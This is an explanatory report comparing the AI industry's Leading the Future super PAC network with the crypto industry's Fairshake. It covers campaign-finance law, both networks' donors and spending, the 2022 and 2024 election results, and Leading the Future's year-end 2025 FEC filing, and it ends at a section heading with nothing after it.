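# Leading the Future and the crypto super PACs: how AI industry election money compares, and what it achieved

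## What is a super PAC, and what do the AI and crypto groups want?

Leading the Future and Fairshake are two networks of political committees that spend industry money on American elections, mostly for Congress. Cryptocurrency companies and investors set up Fairshake in 2023, and it became a major spender in the 2024 elections. AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future in August 2025, modeling it on Fairshake and aiming at the 2026 elections. Both networks consist mainly of super PACs. A super PAC is a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to help or hurt candidates but may not donate to them or coordinate with them. Neither network belongs to a party. Each supports Democrats and Republicans it considers friendly to its industry and opposes some it considers hostile.

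The AI network took the form it did in large part because of Fairshake's apparent success in 2024, so comparing the two also means asking how much of that success was due to Fairshake's spending.

### How unlimited spending became legal

American law distinguishes gifts to a candidate from money that outsiders spend independently to help that candidate. Corporations may not give to federal candidates, and until 2010 they also could not pay for their own election advertising. The advertising ban covered messages that openly urged a candidate's election or defeat, as well as most broadcast, cable and satellite messages that named a candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election.

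Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, made a film about Hillary Clinton, who was then running in the 2008 Democratic presidential primaries. It wanted to pay cable companies to offer the film free on demand shortly before the primaries, but feared civil and criminal penalties under that ban. It sued the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that receives and publishes federal campaign finance reports. On January 21, 2010, the Supreme Court ruled for Citizens United. Campaign Legal Center's *Defending Federal Limits on Corporate Spending in Elections (Citizens United v. FEC)* records the vote as five to four.

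The Court had long accepted limits on gifts to candidates as a way to prevent corruption, since a donor could give in exchange for favors. But it held that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption", whoever pays for them, according to the FEC's (2010) summary. An independent expenditure is spending that urges a candidate's election or defeat without coordination with any campaign. The Court left the ban on corporate gifts to candidates in place. It also upheld the rules that make advertisers identify themselves and report their spending. Eight of the nine justices joined that part, according to USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition*.

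Citizens United let corporations spend on elections independently, but pooling money was still hard because federal law capped what one person could give to a political committee at $5,000 a year. SpeechNow.org, an association that planned to collect money from individuals and use it only for independent expenditures, challenged the cap. The federal appeals court in Washington struck it down for such groups on March 26, 2010. The court reasoned that independent spending cannot corrupt, so gifts to a group that does nothing else cannot corrupt either (FEC, 2010). Super PACs date from this ruling. Under the current definition in the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, they may take unlimited money from individuals, corporations, labor unions and other PACs, but may not pass any of it to candidates, whether in cash, in kind or through coordinated advertising.

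This arrangement rests on a claim about independence that critics dispute. Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants Citizens United overturned, argues in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that a super PAC's presence can determine who is able to run and whether the winner later supports a bill the donors oppose. If that is right, donors can buy influence without striking a bargain with any candidate.

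### What super PACs disclose, and what nonprofits need not

Super PACs must name their donors, but the names can take months to become public. The federal regulation in the eCFR requires a committee to list each person who has given more than $200 in a calendar year, with dates and amounts. In a year without federal elections, most PACs report only twice, and the FEC's *2025 Semi-annual reports (PACs and parties)* calendar lists the deadline for the second report as January 31 of the following year. A committee that started in August 2025 on that schedule did not have to name any donors until the end of January 2026. That is why Leading the Future's January filings were the first official evidence of who was funding it.

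Super PACs report more often in an election year, either quarterly or monthly. According to the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* calendar, the last report before the November 2026 election covered money received up to October 14, and the next was due on December 3. A donor who gave on October 15 could still stay unnamed until a month after the vote.

A super PAC's spending becomes public much sooner than the source of its money, which may take months to appear. The FEC's *Independent expenditures* guidance requires a committee to report within 48 hours once it has spent $10,000 or more on a race. In the last 20 days before an election, the committee must report within 24 hours once it has spent $1,000 or more. Anyone can therefore see which candidates a network is backing almost as soon as the ads run.

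A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit "social welfare" organisation, named after the section of the tax code that covers it. It may lobby, advertise on issues and do some election work, as long as elections are not its main business. It generally does not have to name its donors, so people call its political spending dark money. It must report any independent expenditures to the FEC, but the report need not show who funded the group. It can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the donor.

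Both industries have such a group. Fairshake's affiliate is the Cedar Innovation Foundation, according to Citation Needed, a site that tracks crypto's political money. Leading the Future's is Build American AI, which Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described as an offshoot that would run issue advertisements while the super PAC worked on the midterm races. In its launch announcement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), Leading the Future said its super PACs would make independent expenditures and its nonprofits would develop policy, publish scorecards on legislators, organise supporters and answer critics. The super PACs' FEC reports therefore show only part of what either industry spends on politics.

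### Primaries, general elections and safe seats

Every two years Americans elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. In most states each party first picks its candidate in a primary, held between March and September, and the winners meet in the general election in November. California and a few other states instead put candidates of all parties into a single primary. The 2026 elections were midterms, held halfway through a presidential term.

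Most seats are safe, meaning one party is so strong there that its candidate is almost certain to win in November. Early in 2026, Axios' *The 2026 midterms spending explosion has begun* (2026) counted roughly half a dozen Senate races where the parties' money would concentrate, and called the House battleground "historically small". Elsewhere, voters could have a real choice only in the dominant party's primary. The winner of the Democratic primary in Manhattan, for example, will almost certainly take the seat and may hold it for decades.

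Many primaries offer no real choice either, because sitting members often face no challenger or an unfunded one. OPB's *4 charts show where money is going in the midterms* (2026) found that the average incumbent seeking re-election raised 94% of the money in the primary for that seat. Only 22 lawmakers had raised less than half of the money in their party's primary, either in the latest quarter or overall.

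Outside money therefore has a good chance of deciding who holds a seat in only a small number of races, mainly primaries for safe seats that an incumbent is leaving and the few primaries in which an incumbent is in trouble. Primaries also tend to draw fewer voters and less news coverage than general elections, so an advertising campaign of a few million dollars faces less competition. Because so few races are in doubt, a super PAC can easily inflate its record by backing unchallenged incumbents, whose wins add to its tally whether or not its advertisements changed any votes.

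### What the crypto industry wants

Fairshake registered with the FEC on March 23, 2023, according to Citation Needed. It announced itself publicly that December. In the announcement, Fairshake (2023) reported that it had raised $78 million together with two affiliated super PACs, Protect Progress, which backs Democrats, and Defend American Jobs, which backs Republicans. Its listed supporters included the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The press contact was Josh Vlasto, a Democratic strategist who had worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and then-Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York.

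The network's website states its purpose broadly, as supporting candidates "committed to securing the United States as the home to innovators" (quoted in FactCheck.org's profile *Fairshake*). Donors have been a little more concrete. When a16z crypto, Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, explained its gift in *Contributing to the Fairshake PAC*, it asked for "clear rules of the road" and presented the PAC as a counterweight to the big bank and big tech lobbies.

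The industry is seeking those rules through a market-structure bill called the CLARITY Act. The long-running dispute is over which federal agency should oversee digital tokens. If a token counts as a security, like a share in a company, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it, and its issuer has to register it and publish detailed disclosures. If it counts as a commodity, like wheat or gold, it falls to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, whose rules are less demanding for issuers. The question directly affected the network's largest funders, Ripple and Coinbase, both of which the securities regulator had sued by the middle of 2023. According to the CryptoNewz trade article *Crypto-Funded Super PAC Fairshake Raises $140M Ahead of Midterm Elections*, the bill would divide oversight between the two agencies and needs 60 votes in the Senate. Neither party usually holds that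 many seats, so the industry has a reason to cultivate both.

### What the AI network wants

Vlasto also runs Leading the Future, with Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist whose firm, Targeted Victory, works for much of the party's congressional leadership. When the network launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it had $100 million in backing and planned to support friendly politicians of both parties in national and state races. The first supporters it named were Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Andreessen Horowitz and Conway had also supported Fairshake.

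In its launch announcement, the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority", or make AI's benefits harder to deliver, as well as "those who support that agenda". The announcement named no bill, but it described a policy agenda "at the federal and state levels" and said work would begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported more specific remarks by Moffatt and Vlasto, who complained that opponents would "erect a patchwork of regulation".

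That complaint has since become the core of the programme. By May 2026 the network described its main goal as electing supporters of a federal AI policy, so that companies would not face different rules in each state. Vlasto told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that its candidates would work for "a strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI". The three Democrats it had just endorsed had all said that AI needs regulation, so the network's label for its candidates, "pro-AI", can include people who support some rules. The network has been clearer about which level of government should write the rules than about what they should contain, and a single national framework could be strict or lax.

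Leading the Future's conduct in New York shows more clearly what it wants. In an interview for CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Vlasto called for a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denied that the group opposes state laws, citing its support for the RAISE Act, New York's law on AI developers. The group had also spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who helped lead the effort to pass that law and was running for Congress. Bores had pushed for a tougher version. Governor Kathy Hochul then persuaded legislators to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law, and Leading the Future supported the result. Vlasto's denial is therefore accurate but incomplete, since this evidence suggests that the network will accept a fairly mild state law similar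 to California's but will spend heavily against a politician who wants stricter rules.

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Republican leaders in the House want it for AI, but their attempts had failed as of summer 2026. A rival network, Public First, defends state laws and favours stronger safeguards, but its head, Brad Carson, told CNBC that a truly comprehensive federal law could reasonably displace state laws. The two sides are therefore closer on preemption than their advertising suggests, but they disagree about how much federal regulation must be in place before it overrides state laws.

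Crypto companies wanted to escape a federal regulator, and only Congress could move them to another. AI companies worry at least as much about state legislatures as about Congress, so Leading the Future also has reason to spend on state races, which FEC reports do not cover.

### How much corporations give

For more than a decade after Citizens United, large companies made little use of their new freedom to spend on elections. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, suggests in *The Corporate Spending Surge* (2026) that they thought large public donations were too risky, because a candidate they opposed might win and become more hostile to them. Crypto companies took that risk in 2024, putting more than $170 million into that year's congressional races, over a third of all the corporate money Public Citizen found.

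*The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, by the group's research director, Claypool (2026), added up corporate contributions for every cycle since the ruling. A cycle is the two years ending with a federal general election. Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) extended the count to the end of June, and Common Dreams' *Corporate Political Spending Hits $737 Million in 2026 Midterms* (2026) reported the last total before the election.

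| Cycle | Type of election | Corporate contributions (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Midterm | $12.8 |
| 2012 | Presidential | $84.9 |
| 2014 | Midterm | $31.9 |
| 2016 | Presidential | $117.9 |
| 2018 | Midterm | $71.7 |
| 2020 | Presidential | $111.4 |
| 2022 | Midterm | $184.1 |
| 2024 | Presidential | $461.5 |
| 2026, through March | Midterm | $517.5 |
| 2026, through June | Midterm | $646 |
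| 2026, as published October 29 | Midterm | $737 |

Corporate money had quadrupled since the midterms four years earlier, which are the fairest comparison. Crypto, online betting and Big Tech interests supplied $391 million of the $737 million. AI's share was smaller than the attention it attracted might suggest. Claypool's figures through March show $189 million from crypto companies and $60 million from Big Tech and AI companies together, including $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz for Leading the Future. Much of the crypto money went to groups other than Fairshake, including $56 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump.

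Public Citizen campaigns against corporate election spending, and "corporate supremacist" is its own label, but the numbers come from federal filings. They cover less than the headlines imply. Claypool counted gifts of $5,000 or more from for-profit companies to super PACs and to hybrid PACs, which combine a super PAC with an ordinary one. He counted money given, which a committee may hold for years before spending. The count excludes gifts from individuals, including the $25 million that the Brockmans gave Leading the Future, a third of what the network had received by then. It also excludes dark money and money for state races, such as the $65 million that Meta, the owner of Facebook, committed to state-level super PACs.

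These omissions matter a lot for AI. Campaign Legal Center, which included individuals and nonprofits, found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to the industry's political groups by September 2026. That is three times Claypool's figure for the sector, partly because the count runs to a later date. The larger total also combines money from opposing camps, since it includes gifts from Anthropic, the AI developer that pledged $20 million to the Public First side.

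## What did crypto and other single-interest super PACs do before 2026?

Before Fairshake, executives of the crypto exchange FTX paid for heavy spending in the 2022 Democratic primaries, but their candidate lost the race they spent the most on. A pro-Israel super PAC also spent money in Democratic primaries that year, with better results, and in 2024 two House members it opposed lost their seats. Fairshake and its two affiliates used many of the same methods in 2024 and spent more than three times as much as the pro-Israel group.

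### Sam Bankman-Fried's money in 2022

Protect Our Future was a super PAC whose stated cause was pandemic prevention, not crypto. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, gave $23 million of the $28 million it had raised by the end of June 2022. FTX's head of engineering, Nishad Singh, gave another $1 million. The super PAC took in $28.5 million over the whole cycle, according to *Protect Our Future Pac*, a page on which the news organisation ProPublica republishes federal filings.

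Protect Our Future PAC put more than 40% of its election spending into a single House primary. Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate who had called pandemic prevention his first priority, was running in Oregon's 6th District, a new seat with no incumbent. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* lists $10.45 million in support of Flynn, out of $24.2 million for all races. The PAC spent almost $940,000 more opposing Andrea Salinas, a state legislator and the only Democrat it opposed. Salinas won the May primary with about twice Flynn's vote, and then won the seat.

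The super PAC's advertisements made Flynn well known but not popular, even though outside money should matter most in an open-seat primary like this one, where few voters knew the candidates. Flynn had no local following for the advertisements to build on, and rival candidates made an issue of the out-of-state billionaire paying for them.

Crypto investors also had an openly crypto-focused committee, GMI PAC, which was smaller than Protect Our Future and whose backers included FTX executives. It worked partly through Web3 Forward, an affiliate for Democrats and an early version of the party arms that Fairshake later used. Web3 Forward backed Jasmine Crockett in a Dallas House primary, which she won in a runoff against Jane Hope Hamilton. Protect Our Future and the retiring congresswoman also supported Crockett, so her win is weak evidence for the power of crypto money.

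FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Prosecutors had also accused him of steering tens of millions of dollars in illegal contributions to both parties to influence crypto regulation, but they eventually dropped the campaign finance charge, as Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* (2024) recounts. Bankman-Fried later admitted that he had probably given tens of millions to Republicans through dark money, according to Schwartz's *Crypto has become one of the most powerful forces in political donations* (2024). The public filings, which make him look like a Democratic donor, therefore leave out much of his political giving.

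FTX's collapse also changed what the industry needed from politics. According to Schwartz, crypto was not yet a partisan issue in 2022, and members of both parties were working on bills. After FTX failed, those bills stalled, many Democrats became more worried about consumers, and Republicans grew angry at the Securities and Exchange Commission's aggressive enforcement. Fairshake registered four months after the collapse, with new donors, and faced a less friendly Congress.

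### The pro-Israel super PAC

The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC) is the best-known pro-Israel lobby in Washington. As recently as 2021 it stayed out of election spending to look politically neutral, according to Shaw (2024) in the money-in-politics site Sludge. It then set up a super PAC, United Democracy Project, which spent mainly in Democratic primaries. Protect Our Future had spent about $21 million by late July 2022, and only United Democracy Project and the conservative Club for Growth Action had spent more.

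The Intercept (2024) listed Glenn Ivey, Valerie Foushee, Don Davis, Shontel Brown, Henry Cuellar and Adam Hollier among the Democrats AIPAC supported in 2022. Five of the six won their primaries. Ivey beat former congresswoman Donna Edwards in Maryland, and Cuellar survived a challenge from Jessica Cisneros in Texas by fewer than 300 votes. Hollier lost to Shri Thanedar in Detroit. AIPAC also spent against Andy Levin, a Jewish congressman from Michigan, who lost to another sitting Democrat, Haley Stevens, after redistricting put them in the same district.

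In 2024 United Democracy Project raised $87.2 million and made $37.9 million in independent expenditures, according to the FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2025). Well over half of that spending went into two primaries against members of "the Squad", a group of left-wing House Democrats who had criticised Israel's conduct of the war in Gaza.

The first was in New York's 16th District, where George Latimer, the Westchester county executive, challenged Jamaal Bowman. The committee had spent $14.6 million there by June 21, four days before the vote, according to its FEC filing (2024). Shaw found that no outside group had ever spent as much on one House race. The largest outside group on Bowman's side, the Working Families Party, spent $1.3 million, according to ProPublica's *New York’s 16th District House Race*. Latimer won by about 17 points.

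Very little of the advertising was about Israel. AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, found that the committee's ads praised Latimer as a "real progressive" and attacked Bowman's voting record as "hurting New York". Walsh (2024), in *New York Sixteen Primary Reaches Record High in Political Ad Spending*, put total ad spending in the race at $24.8 million, then a record for a House primary, with 60% of it from United Democracy Project.

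Bowman had other problems. Latimer had held local office for decades and was popular in Westchester, where most of the district's voters lived. The House had censured Bowman for setting off a fire alarm in a congressional building. Polls in early June already showed Latimer well ahead, but the committee's advertisements had been running for weeks by then and may explain part of his lead.

Cori Bush of Missouri lost a closer primary on August 6. United Democracy Project spent more than $5.2 million against Bush and $3.3 million for the challenger, St. Louis County prosecutor Wesley Bell. Its total had reached $8.4 million a week before the vote, according to the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2024). Bell won by five to six points. Federal investigators were examining how Bush's campaign had paid for security, which would have hurt Bush even without the advertising.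 But the margin was narrow and the spending lopsided enough that the money could plausibly have decided the race.

The group also had failures. It spent about $4.6 million to keep Dave Min, a California state senator, from advancing in the primary for a House seat in Orange County. Min advanced anyway and won the seat in November.

### Where Fairshake's money came from

Fairshake raised its money from very few donors. Citation Needed's *Fairshake* page lists $46.5 million from Coinbase and its executives, $45 million from Ripple, $44 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $15 million from the trading firm Jump Crypto. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave half of that firm's total. The first three donors supplied more than four fifths of the $162.5 million listed. Each of the three gave $25 million in May 2024, Ripple on May 15 and Coinbase and the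 Andreessen Horowitz founders on May 30.

The FEC's total is much higher, at $260.1 million in receipts for the two-year cycle. The latest gift on Citation Needed's list dates from September 29, 2024, while the FEC's total runs to the end of December, so later gifts explain at least part of the gap. Receipts can also include money that is not a donation, such as interest and refunds, so it is safest to treat $260.1 million as an upper limit on what donors gave to Fairshake itself.

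Adding the receipts of the two party arms to that figure would count most of their money twice, because it had already passed through Fairshake. Defend American Jobs, the Republican arm, got $54.6 million of its $59.1 million through Fairshake, according to Citation Needed's *Defend American Jobs*. Protect Progress, the Democratic arm, got $31.7 million of its $36.7 million the same way, according to Citation Needed's *Protect Progress*.

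Much of this money came directly from companies. Molly White (2024), who runs Citation Needed, reproduced the main findings of Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (2024). She reported that by August 2024 Fairshake and its arms had received nearly $114 million from companies in under a year and a half, while the super PAC for Senate Republicans had taken 14 years to collect about $119 million from companies.

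### Where Fairshake's money went

Defend American Jobs made $57.8 million in independent expenditures, Fairshake $40.7 million and Protect Progress $34.5 million, for a total of $133.0 million (FEC, 2025). Nothing is counted twice in this total, because each committee reports only its own independent expenditures. More than half of the money went into four Senate races.

The table covers every Senate race the network entered and its most notable House primaries. The amounts come from ProPublica's *Fairshake Independent Expenditures*, *Defend American Jobs Independent Expenditures* and *Protect Progress Independent Expenditures*. The totals at the top of the first two pages differ from the FEC's, but the individual payments listed below them add up to the FEC's totals.

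| Candidate | Network spending (millions) | Contest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Moreno (R) | $40.1 for | Ohio Senate, against Sherrod Brown | Won |
| Elissa Slotkin (D) | $10.0 for | Michigan Senate, against Mike Rogers | Won |
| Katie Porter (D) | $10.0 against | California Senate primary | Lost |
| Ruben Gallego (D) | $10.0 for | Arizona Senate, against Kari Lake | Won |
| Dan Helmer (D) | $4.0 for | Virginia 10th District primary | Lost to Suhas Subramanyam |
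| John Curtis (R) | $1.9 for, $1.5 against rival Trent Staggs | Utah Senate primary | Won |
| Jim Justice (R) | $3.0 for | West Virginia Senate primary, against Alex Mooney | Won |
| Jim Banks (R) | $3.0 for | Indiana Senate primary, no opponent on the ballot | Won |
| Shomari Figures (D) | $2.4 for, $0.2 against rival Anthony Daniels | Alabama 2nd District primary and runoff | Won |
| Jamaal Bowman (D) | $2.1 against | New York 16th District primary | Lost to George Latimer |
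| Cori Bush (D) | $1.4 against | Missouri 1st District primary | Lost to Wesley Bell |

Fairshake entered the last two races late, reporting its first spending against Bowman on June 14, eleven days before his primary, and against Bush on July 24, less than two weeks before hers. By then United Democracy Project had spent several times as much in both races. Fairshake spent fairly little for a share in two famous defeats, and its contribution cannot be separated from that of the larger campaign it joined.

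### Katie Porter and the California primary

Porter, a House Democrat from Orange County, was running for an open Senate seat. Her main opponents were two other House Democrats, Adam Schiff and Barbara Lee, and Steve Garvey, a Republican and former baseball star. Only the top two finishers in California's all-party primary advance to the November election. Fairshake reportedly expected Porter to become an ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, one of the crypto industry's fiercest critics. It reported three large airtime purchases between February 13 and February 27, 2024, which made up almost all of its $10 million. The ads attacked Porter's honesty and did not mention crypto.

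Porter finished third on March 5 with about 15% of the vote and blamed an "onslaught of billionaires". Schwartz reported that a spokesperson for one of the crypto super PACs thanked Porter for the credit. The exchange suited the industry because Porter's complaint implied that its spending had worked.

Polls suggest that Garvey's rise, rather than the campaign against Porter, was the main cause of her defeat. Pollsters at the University of California, Berkeley had Porter at 17% in January, before the campaign against her began, and at 19% in the last days of February, after most of the money had been spent. Over the same period, Garvey rose from 13% to 27% as Republican voters settled on him. Schiff ran advertisements calling Garvey too conservative, which raised Garvey's standing among Republicans and made Schiff more likely to face an easy opponent in November.

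Garvey and Schiff each won about 32%, so Porter would have needed roughly twice as many votes to advance. Her final share was a little below the last Berkeley poll. Fairshake may well have taken some late support from her, or stopped her from gaining more, but it is hard to believe it halved her vote.

### Sherrod Brown and Ohio

The industry cared most about Brown's race. As chair of the Senate Banking Committee, he could hold up any crypto bill that came before it, and he was seeking re-election in a state that had been moving toward the Republicans for a decade. His opponent, Bernie Moreno, enthusiastically supported crypto.

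Defend American Jobs reported a $12 million airtime purchase on August 22, 2024, and four more purchases of $5.7 million to $7.6 million each by September 24. The network spent about 30% of its total for the cycle on Moreno's race. The committee reported all of this spending as support for Moreno, although people usually describe it as a campaign against Brown.

Moreno won, and Fairshake claimed credit almost at once. "Thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate", it said of Brown in a statement quoted in White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, concluded that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career", according to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). He had made a similar point before the campaign, telling a panel in September 2023 that "Money moves the needle", according to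 Schwartz.

The election results give good reason to doubt the claim. Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points, up from about 8 in 2020, while Moreno won by less than 4. Brown therefore did much better than his party's presidential candidate but still lost, because too many Ohioans were voting Republican for other reasons. A poll in March had Brown slightly ahead, so later advertising may have turned the race around, but the same shift would be expected if Republicans who were undecided about Moreno in March chose to vote for him in the autumn.

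WinSenate, a super PAC for Senate Democrats, spent $72.3 million against Moreno, according to ProPublica's *Win Senate Independent Expenditures*, almost twice what crypto super PACs spent in his favour. Both candidates also had many other backers. To decide the race, the crypto money would have had to move nearly 2% of voters from Brown to Moreno in a state where almost every household was already seeing advertisements for both sides. That could have happened, but Moreno's victory alone is not evidence that it did.

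Montana's Senate race offers a rough comparison. Coinbase's head of US policy had described Brown and Jon Tester, Montana's Democratic senator and another crypto sceptic, as an "opportunity" for the industry, and in March Fairshake's spokesman said the network planned to be active in Montana. None of the three committees reported any spending on Tester's race, and he lost by about 7 points in a state that Trump carried by about 20. A Democratic senator in a Republican state could therefore lose in 2024 without Fairshake's help. But Montana is more Republican than Ohio, so Tester's defeat does not show whether Brown would have lost without crypto's $40 million.

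Armstrong's prediction also turned out to be wrong, since Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio again in 2026. But for two years other politicians had only Brown's 2024 loss to go by, and the industry's account of it was simple and frightening.

### Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego

While trying to unseat one Democratic senator, the network spent about $20 million to elect two other Democrats to the Senate. Protect Progress split the money almost evenly between two House members running for open seats, Slotkin in Michigan and Gallego in Arizona. Its purchases for both started in early September and ended before October.

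Both won in states that Trump carried, so the national swing toward Republicans cannot explain their wins as it can explain the result in Ohio. Gallego won Arizona by more than 2 points, and his opponent, Kari Lake, can explain a good part of that result. She had lost the 2022 race for governor, refused to accept the defeat and alienated many moderate Republicans.

Slotkin's win is the one that crypto money is most likely to have affected. She beat Mike Rogers, a former Republican congressman, by about 19,000 votes out of more than 5 million. In a race that close, $10 million of advertising could have made the difference, but so could many other things, including the much larger sums that the parties' own groups spent there. The industry nevertheless built its reputation on Ohio, because defeating a committee chair gives other members of Congress a reason to be careful about opposing it,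 and electing a friendly Democrat does not.

Backing Democrats also helped the industry keep its ties to both parties. If the network had spent only on Moreno, it would have looked like part of the Republican campaign.

### House incumbents in close races

Fairshake itself spent $25.9 million on 18 House races in the autumn of 2024. It backed the incumbent in every race, spending about $13.3 million on nine Democrats and $12.6 million on nine Republicans. A group that wanted one party to control the House would not have divided its money this way, because much of the effect on the balance of seats would cancel out.

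Most of these districts were competitive, and five of the 18 members lost: Democrats Yadira Caraveo of Colorado and Mary Peltola of Alaska, and Republicans Michelle Steel and Mike Garcia of California and Lori Chavez-DeRemer of Oregon. Steel received $2.8 million, the most of the 18, and lost by fewer than 700 votes. The five who lost received $9.4 million of the $25.9 million.

These losses attracted little attention, partly because nobody took them as a verdict on crypto. The Democrats who beat Steel and Garcia had not run against the industry, and Fairshake had no reason to antagonise them by publicising its failure. People drew lessons about crypto's power only from the California and Ohio races, both of which ended as the industry wanted.

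### Primaries, including the losses

The arms also entered about two dozen party primaries, many of them for safe open seats. Defend American Jobs backed Republicans such as Riley Moore in West Virginia, Craig Goldman in Texas and Brian Jack in Georgia, usually spending between $500,000 and $1.3 million on each. All three won. It also spent nearly $1.9 million to protect William Timmons, a South Carolina congressman who narrowly survived a challenge from the right.

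Super PAC money was most likely to have decided the primary in Arizona's 3rd District, a safe Democratic seat in Phoenix. Protect Progress spent almost $1.4 million for Yassamin Ansari, who beat Raquel Terán by 39 votes after a recount. That much advertising in a House primary probably changed at least 39 votes, though no one can prove it.

Candidates backed by crypto groups lost less often than they won, but losses were not rare. John Bradford lost a Republican primary in North Carolina, and Blake Masters lost one in Arizona, each after receiving more than $500,000 in support. Andrei Cherny, a Democrat, lost in another Arizona district. The most expensive House loss was Dan Helmer's in Virginia, where crypto groups spent $4.0 million, their fifth-largest sum in any race that year, according to Citation Needed's *Follow the crypto 2024*.

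Protect Progress had backed Helmer, but in October, four months after Suhas Subramanyam defeated him, it bought $100,000 of advertising for Subramanyam. Subramanyam was by then the favourite in a district that leaned Democratic, and the purchase was too small and too late to help him much. It makes more sense as an attempt to repair relations with someone who would soon be voting on crypto bills.

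### Small sums in safe seats

Many of the network's payments followed that logic. Its earliest advertisements, in September and October 2023, supported 13 House members of both parties at a total cost of $1.25 million, or roughly $46,000 to $127,000 each. With the general election more than a year away, the advertisements could hardly win votes, but they could show members of Congress that the network supported them. Two of the 13, the Republican Patrick McHenry and the Democrat Wiley Nickel, both of North Carolina, did not run for the House again. McHenry chaired the House Financial Services Committee, which handles crypto legislation.

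McHenry's retirement opened a contest for the committee's chairmanship. On October 15, 2024, Defend American Jobs reported buying $100,000 of airtime for each of three of the Republicans competing for the post: Andy Barr of Kentucky, French Hill of Arkansas and Bill Huizenga of Michigan. All three were favourites to keep their seats. Any of them would have had recent help from the crypto industry if he became chair, as Hill did.

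Protect Progress made similar $100,000 purchases for Democrats, including Ro Khanna of California and Ritchie Torres of New York, whose seats were among the safest in the country. Defend American Jobs spent far more on Jim Banks in Indiana, buying $3 million of airtime in February, when a challenger was still fighting in court for a place on the primary ballot. By the time of the primary, Banks had no opponent left on the ballot. He already had Trump's endorsement and would have been the clear favourite even if the challenger had stayed on.

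White calls this the "back the winners" strategy and argues that it both rewards loyalty and improves the network's record. Fairshake later claimed to have won 91% of its races in 2024, and seats like these account for much of that figure. The recipients included a committee chair, three candidates to succeed him and a Democrat whom the network had just tried to keep out of Congress. Backing any safe incumbent would have raised the win rate, so this choice of recipients suggests that the record was a useful by-product.

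Fairshake ended 2024 with $64.2 million in cash, more than any other super PAC except Democracy PAC II, according to the FEC's *PAC Table 12d* (2025). United Democracy Project was third, with $28.8 million. Few super PACs have that much left after a presidential election, because most exist to win that election. Fairshake could start the next cycle by reminding lawmakers that Brown had lost and that it still had money to spend.

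## What did Leading the Future's January 2026 filings show?

The reports that Leading the Future's super PACs filed on January 30, 2026 show about $51 million received and just under $50 million left. Leading the Future announced much larger totals that month, saying that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million. Fairshake entered its second cycle with $64.2 million, which is less than the balance Leading the Future announced but more than its super PACs reported.

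According to the news outlet NOTUS, the announced total included the network's nonprofit advocacy groups, which do not report their fundraising to the FEC. Some gap between that total and the filings was therefore expected, but not necessarily one of nearly $75 million. Many accounts of the network's size rely on the announced total. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), for example, gave both the $50.1 million in the filings and the "more than $125 million" the network claimed.

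### The year-end report, line by line

Super PACs report their finances on a standard form that starts with summary pages and then lists individual receipts and payments. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) is 16 pages and covers August 15, 2025, when the committee registered, through December 31. The main figures are below, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Line | What it records | Amount |
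|---|---|---|
| 6(b) | Cash at the start of the period | $0 |
| 11(a)(i) | Contributions listed by donor | $50,100,000 |
| 11(a)(ii) | Smaller contributions, not listed by donor | $0 |
| 17 | Other income, here bank interest | $210,579 |
| 19 | Total receipts | $50,310,579 |
| 21(b) | Operating costs | $539,408 |
| 23 | Contributions to other political committees | $10,000,000 |
| 24 | Independent expenditures | $0 |
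| 29 | Other disbursements | $500,000 |
| 31 | Total disbursements | $11,039,408 |
| 8 | Cash on hand on December 31 | $39,271,172 |

The cash on hand equals receipts minus disbursements, and the committee reported no debts. The zero on line 11(a)(ii) means it had no small donors. The zero on line 24 means Leading the Future itself had not bought any advertising for or against a federal candidate, leaving that to its party arms.

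Leading the Future received $50.1 million in contributions in 2025, although its network had been calling itself a $100 million operation since August. All of it came from four donors. On August 22, a week after the committee registered, Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million through its company A16Z Capital Management, LLC, and Perplexity gave $100,000. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each on September 12.

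The Brockmans gave another $25 million to the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc. in the same month. Before that, Greg Brockman's largest political donation had been $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to WIRED reporting relayed by Attack of the Fanboy.

### Whether the Andreessen Horowitz money is corporate or personal

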